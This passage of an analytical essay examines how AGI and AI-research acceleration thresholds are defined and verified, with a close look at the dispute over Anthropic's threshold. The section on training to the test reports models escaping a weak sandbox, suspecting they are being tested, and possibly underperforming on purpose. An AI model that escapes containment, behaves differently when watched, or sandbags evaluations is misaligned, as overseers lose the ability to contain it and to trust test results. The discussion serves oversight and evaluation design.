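| Generality | low | partial |
| Autonomy | low | partial |
| Comparison group | low | partial |
| Stability | unstable | partial |

The popular definition in the middle column does badly because whoever claims AGI can choose both the tasks and the people. The charter's definition at least uses workers as the comparison, but it leaves open which occupations count, how good the work must be, and how much supervision is allowed. Aguilera Briones marks it down on autonomy for implying a position without stating one. That reason seems wrong, since the definition begins with "highly autonomous". But "highly" doesn't specify how many times a person may step in, so the grade may still be right.

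Aguilera Briones also applied the framework to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only the popular definition supported the claim on evidence from 2024 and 2025. Definitions based on levels of ability, psychological tests or efficient learning did not, and the claim could not be judged under an economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

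Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the rules and gave all the grades, and acknowledges that other people still need to apply the framework to see whether they would give the same grades. The five points are still sensible, and they make a useful checklist for criteria that people have already committed to.

### Metaculus's two questions

The forecasting site Metaculus has asked since 2020 when AGI will arrive, in an easier and a harder version. The easier question is about "weakly general" AI. A single system has to:

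- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal
- score at least 90% on sentences that take common sense to interpret
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from pictures of the pages
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

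For the harder question, the system has to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, in which the judges try hard to expose it as a machine. It also has to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from the instructions, score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on a large public set of exam questions, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

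These conditions are far more definite than anything in OpenAI's charter, and a company can't meet them by bundling separate programs. But some are now outdated. The Loebner Prize no longer runs. The SAT condition allows fewer than ten such exams in the training data, which was a reasonable precaution against memorising in 2020, but today's models are trained on much of the internet. A model that can do university mathematics could therefore fail because its training data contains too many SAT exams.

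Someone also has to run the tests and announce the result. Jones and Bergen's longest Turing test lasted 15 minutes, and few laboratories have a commercial reason to run a two-hour one. A forecast on these questions therefore depends partly on whether anyone will run the tests.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Their list has ten tasks. AI would have to follow a new film and know when to laugh, answer questions about a new novel, write short biographies and legal briefs without inventing anything, and learn almost any new video game within hours. It would also have to write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert and translate ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The other tasks are to write a Pulitzer-worthy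 book, write an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and make a Nobel-worthy discovery, all three with little or no human help.

Brundage wins the bet if a panel judges that AI can do eight of the ten tasks. Three of the tasks call for prize-winning work, so AI has to manage at least one of those. Hardly any person could, so Brundage might lose even if a system is as general as a person. He staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he breaks even on average only if the chance of success is about 91%.

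The list works well as a bet because both men committed to it years in advance. It is less useful as a definition of AGI, although Marcus pointed to it when Huang announced that AGI had arrived. The panel could settle the proof task by running a program, but would have to rely on taste to decide whether a screenplay deserved an Oscar.

### The panel that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a contract in which billions of dollars depended on the meaning of AGI. Under the original terms, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft would have no rights to the technology that came after. OpenAI could therefore have gained at Microsoft's expense by deciding that it had reached AGI.

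In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so. This was a better answer to who certifies AGI, but the companies did not name the panel's members or specify the test in their announcement. The experts would have had to choose a definition themselves, knowing which company each choice favoured.

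The companies renegotiated in April 2026. With a great deal of money at stake, both preferred a fixed end date to one that depended on a definition of general AI, so OpenAI's payments now run until 2030 regardless of what its technology can do. That leaves such a panel with little to decide.

### Company thresholds for AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published thresholds for AI's effect on AI research. The companies use these thresholds to decide when they need stronger safeguards, not whether AGI exists. None requires general ability, but they are the closest thing to written criteria for a self-feeding cascade.

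| Company and version | Threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | AI does research better than any human scientist, or a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
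| Google DeepMind, September 2025, automation | AI can fully replace any Google team working on better AI, at about the same cost |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress is twice as fast as before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI |

If AI doubled the pace of progress at all three companies, Anthropic would have reached its threshold, OpenAI would be far short of fivefold progress, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether "substantially" includes a doubling.

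A threshold for the overall pace of progress also gives a rather late warning. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI has to help researchers before that pace doubles. If computing power grows steadily, better methods have to arrive roughly two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding those methods, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers have to become four to nine times as productive (2² to 3²). Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Cotra guesses that the required productivity multiple was about ten by late 2026.

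The exact number is very uncertain, but AI will clearly have been changing researchers' work for a while by the time a company's overall progress doubles. Companies would reach a threshold for researchers' productivity sooner, but they mostly measure that productivity by asking their staff, who are poor judges of it.

### How Anthropic's threshold was put to the test

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more dangerous, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Cotra, a researcher at METR who did not work on METR's assessment of Anthropic or see the unredacted version, summarises the July 2026 wording as two conditions. Anthropic has to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It also has to be plausible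 that AI automating the research caused this, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. According to 80,000 Hours, which publishes advice and podcasts about AI risks, Anthropic plans by that point to have made its AI much harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development.

Anthropic applied the threshold in its Risk Report of 14 August. The report covers February to July, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about it. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic concluded it had not reached the threshold, but was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Its best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, so it could no longer point to a task its models couldn't do.

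METR, which had seen a private version of the report, published its review on 5 November. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what it called the company's early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible, because an early warning should come before the danger. In a companion assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier rate.

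Anthropic had already begun to change its position. On 2 November it amended the documents for its stock market listing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a new passage in which the company warns that its estimates and its expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" the definition. On 6 November Cotra went further, concluding from her reading of METR's assessment and the policy that the threshold had "already been crossed".

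Three days later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. In the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, Anthropic decided that the model did not cross the threshold for automated research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz objected that METR's findings gave Anthropic no grounds for confidence in that decision.

According to 80,000 Hours, the company then reversed itself. Its latest listing document reportedly states that it has crossed the line, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models, and that it is evaluating the implications. This secondhand account goes further than the 2 November filing, which said "may imminently meet". Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised an analysis that would also cover where the company stood against its policy and what new safety and security steps it was taking, according to the statement ETV Bharat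 reproduces.

### Which words caused the dispute?

The threshold of "twice" was hard to apply because METR's estimates, 1.97 and 1.9, were so close to 2, and the uncertainty extended to both sides of it. Anthropic could truthfully say that it hadn't shown that progress had doubled, and its critics could truthfully say that it hadn't ruled this out. A threshold needs a rule for cases where the uncertainty extends to both sides of it.

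The baseline matters just as much. If Anthropic's index has recently been rising by about 29 points a year, as dprkay's reading of METR's chart suggests, an earlier rate of 15 points a year gives a factor of 1.93, and a rate of 14.5 gives 2. That half-point difference, well within measurement error, would change the verdict. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy, in Cotra's paraphrase, uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate had been 18 points a year, the factor would be only 1.6. However, AI was already writing some of Anthropic's code in 2025, so a baseline that excluded AI's help might be lower than METR's.

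It is also unclear what counts as the pace of progress when one model is unusually large. According to 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord treats part of the rise as a one-off gain from the bigger training run behind Mythos and gets a factor of about 1.4.

The words "observe or expect" make the condition much easier to meet. On a literal reading, a company that expects its progress to double soon has already met it. The November filing's phrase "may imminently meet" is therefore odd. Anthropic might have meant that it was not yet confident enough in the expectation, but then the policy would have to specify how confident it must be.

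"Attributable" has at least two possible meanings here. It could mean that progress has doubled and AI is a plausible cause, or that AI's contribution alone is enough to double the pace. If METR's guess about AI's share of the speed-up is right, counting only that share lowers the factor from 1.9 to about 1.7. Cotra's paraphrase fits the first meaning better, and under that meaning Anthropic was at the threshold or very near it.

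Finally, people were judging different things. Mowshowitz points out that METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace includes the effect of Model 4, which the company had not released, whereas Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the slightly older Model 3. METR had also tested an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the released version. A system card covers one model, but a company's work is accelerated by all the models it uses, including unreleased ones. Anthropic could therefore be right that Mythos 5.2 alone did not cross the threshold, even if the company as a whole did.

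A less ambiguous rule might read: "The threshold is met when an outside auditor finds at least a 20% chance that the company's index, including unreleased models, has risen over the past 12 months at twice its average rate from March 2024 to October 2025." People could still dispute the choice of index or the 20%, but they would have to do it before the results came in.

### Training to the test, and models that notice one

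Publishing a criterion gives companies a target. If a famous definition of AGI required a robot to assemble a model Ferrari, a company could train its robot on thousands of model kits, and the robot's success would be weak evidence that it could fix a tap. Metaculus's exam questions and programming problems are public, so developers may have trained on them without trying to pass. Whoever sets a criterion can reduce this problem by publishing the kind of task, the marking scheme and the pass mark in advance while keeping the actual tasks secret.

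Secret tasks don't help if the model can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic put recent models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox, an enclosed computer environment that a model isn't supposed to leave. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share in which each model used passwords or files from outside:

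| Model | Scenarios (%) |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1 |

This may be the great improvement it appears to be, but Mythos 5.2 and its twin, Fable 5.2, also expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. A model that stays in the sandbox because it suspects a test might leave it during ordinary work.

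The same weakness affects tests of ability. If a model had learned that high scores lead to restrictions, it might do worse on purpose, and the company could fail to notice that the model had crossed a threshold. Observing models during real work would help, because they are less likely to treat that work as a test. A criterion for acceleration is less vulnerable, since a company's progress over a whole year is hard for any one model to fake.

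### Who should judge?

Anthropic set its own threshold, held most of the evidence and judged whether the threshold had been met, while preparing to sell shares. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that on 10 November, the day after the Mythos 5.2 release, Anthropic offered shares at $70 to $78. The offering and a private sale to business partners could together raise up to $90.4 billion, and the top price would value the company at about $1.02 trillion.

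The company also had different incentives when writing each document. Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its listing documents, so its lawyers have reason to mention a threshold that might be near. Declaring the threshold crossed in a system card creates pressure to carry out expensive safeguards. Nobody has shown that these incentives explain why the filing of 2 November was worded with more concern than the system card a week later, but readers can't rule it out. That is a good reason to have someone other than the company decide whether the threshold has been crossed.

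Outside reviewers have already caught errors. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR also noticed that the company's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which is roughly what METR later found in the autumn. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from elsewhere and would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

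METR isn't a perfect judge either. It is funded by donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but it depends on AI companies for access and can't publish what they want kept secret. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let elected officials see the evidence that METR could not describe.

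Governments can write definitions as well as demand evidence. A US federal definition was due by 28 November 2026. An official definition would at least come from someone other than the companies, but a government that wants to avoid regulating AI, or to claim victory over a rival country, can choose a definition that suits it. Aguilera Briones argues that moving the decision from a foreign laboratory to a national ministry only changes who can abuse it, unless the public can challenge the definition and courts can review it.

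A company could propose a threshold, an outside body could approve and publish the wording, and a separate team with full access could decide whether the company has met it. The company then couldn't reinterpret a term such as "twice" after seeing the result. The team would still need the company's help, because the company would know the most about its own models.

### Declaring too early and too late

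How much evidence a judge should demand depends on what happens after the verdict. Let *E* be the cost of declaring a threshold crossed when it hasn't been, and *L* the cost of failing to declare it when it has. If the probability that the threshold has been crossed is *p*, the expected cost of declaring is (1 − *p*) × *E*, and the expected cost of waiting is *p* × *L*. Declaring is the cheaper choice when

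*p* > *E* / (*E* + *L*)

With some invented costs, the same rule gives very different standards of proof:

| Consequence of the verdict | *E* | *L* | Declare when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company strengthens its security | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| A scientific body announces AGI | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A partner loses rights under a contract | 4 | 1 | 80% |

METR's estimate for Anthropic implies roughly an even chance that progress had doubled. That was more than enough reason to strengthen security, if a stolen model or an unsupervised research system would do far more damage than unnecessary safeguards. It would have been a poor reason to cancel a partner's rights. Aguilera Briones similarly distinguishes definitions used to settle claims from those used to trigger protection, where more false alarms are acceptable.

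False alarms can also do harm. If a company declared a dangerous threshold crossed every few months and nothing happened, staff and governments would stop listening. Declaring AGI too early can also attract investment to a system that can't do what buyers expect, as Ng fears. These harms are a reason to have separate criteria for an early warning and a final verdict, with different names so that reporters don't confuse them.

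### Criteria for the three conditions

The criteria below are assembled from published proposals and cover each part of a rapid, human-general and self-feeding cascade. Ng's proposal doesn't specify a number of jobs, so the 59 comes from the earlier calculation for his trial period.

| Condition | What to observe | Measure | Threshold and source | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | A company's best models, including unreleased ones, improve faster than before | Yearly gain on a capability index, with the index and baseline years fixed beforehand | Twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much (Anthropic's policy, as paraphrased by Cotra) | An outside team such as METR, with access to unreleased scores |
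| Human-general | One system learns unfamiliar jobs in many fields and does them | Trials lasting several days, with jobs the developer doesn't know in advance | Work as good as a skilled person's (Ng), in 59 randomly chosen jobs without a failure | Independent judges, with professionals doing the same jobs for comparison |
| Self-feeding | Better models raise research output enough to produce the next gain without faster growth in chips or staff | Strength of the loop, *r* × *s*, from randomised trials and records of research spending | Above 1 (Cunningham and colleagues) | Economists and auditors with access to company records |
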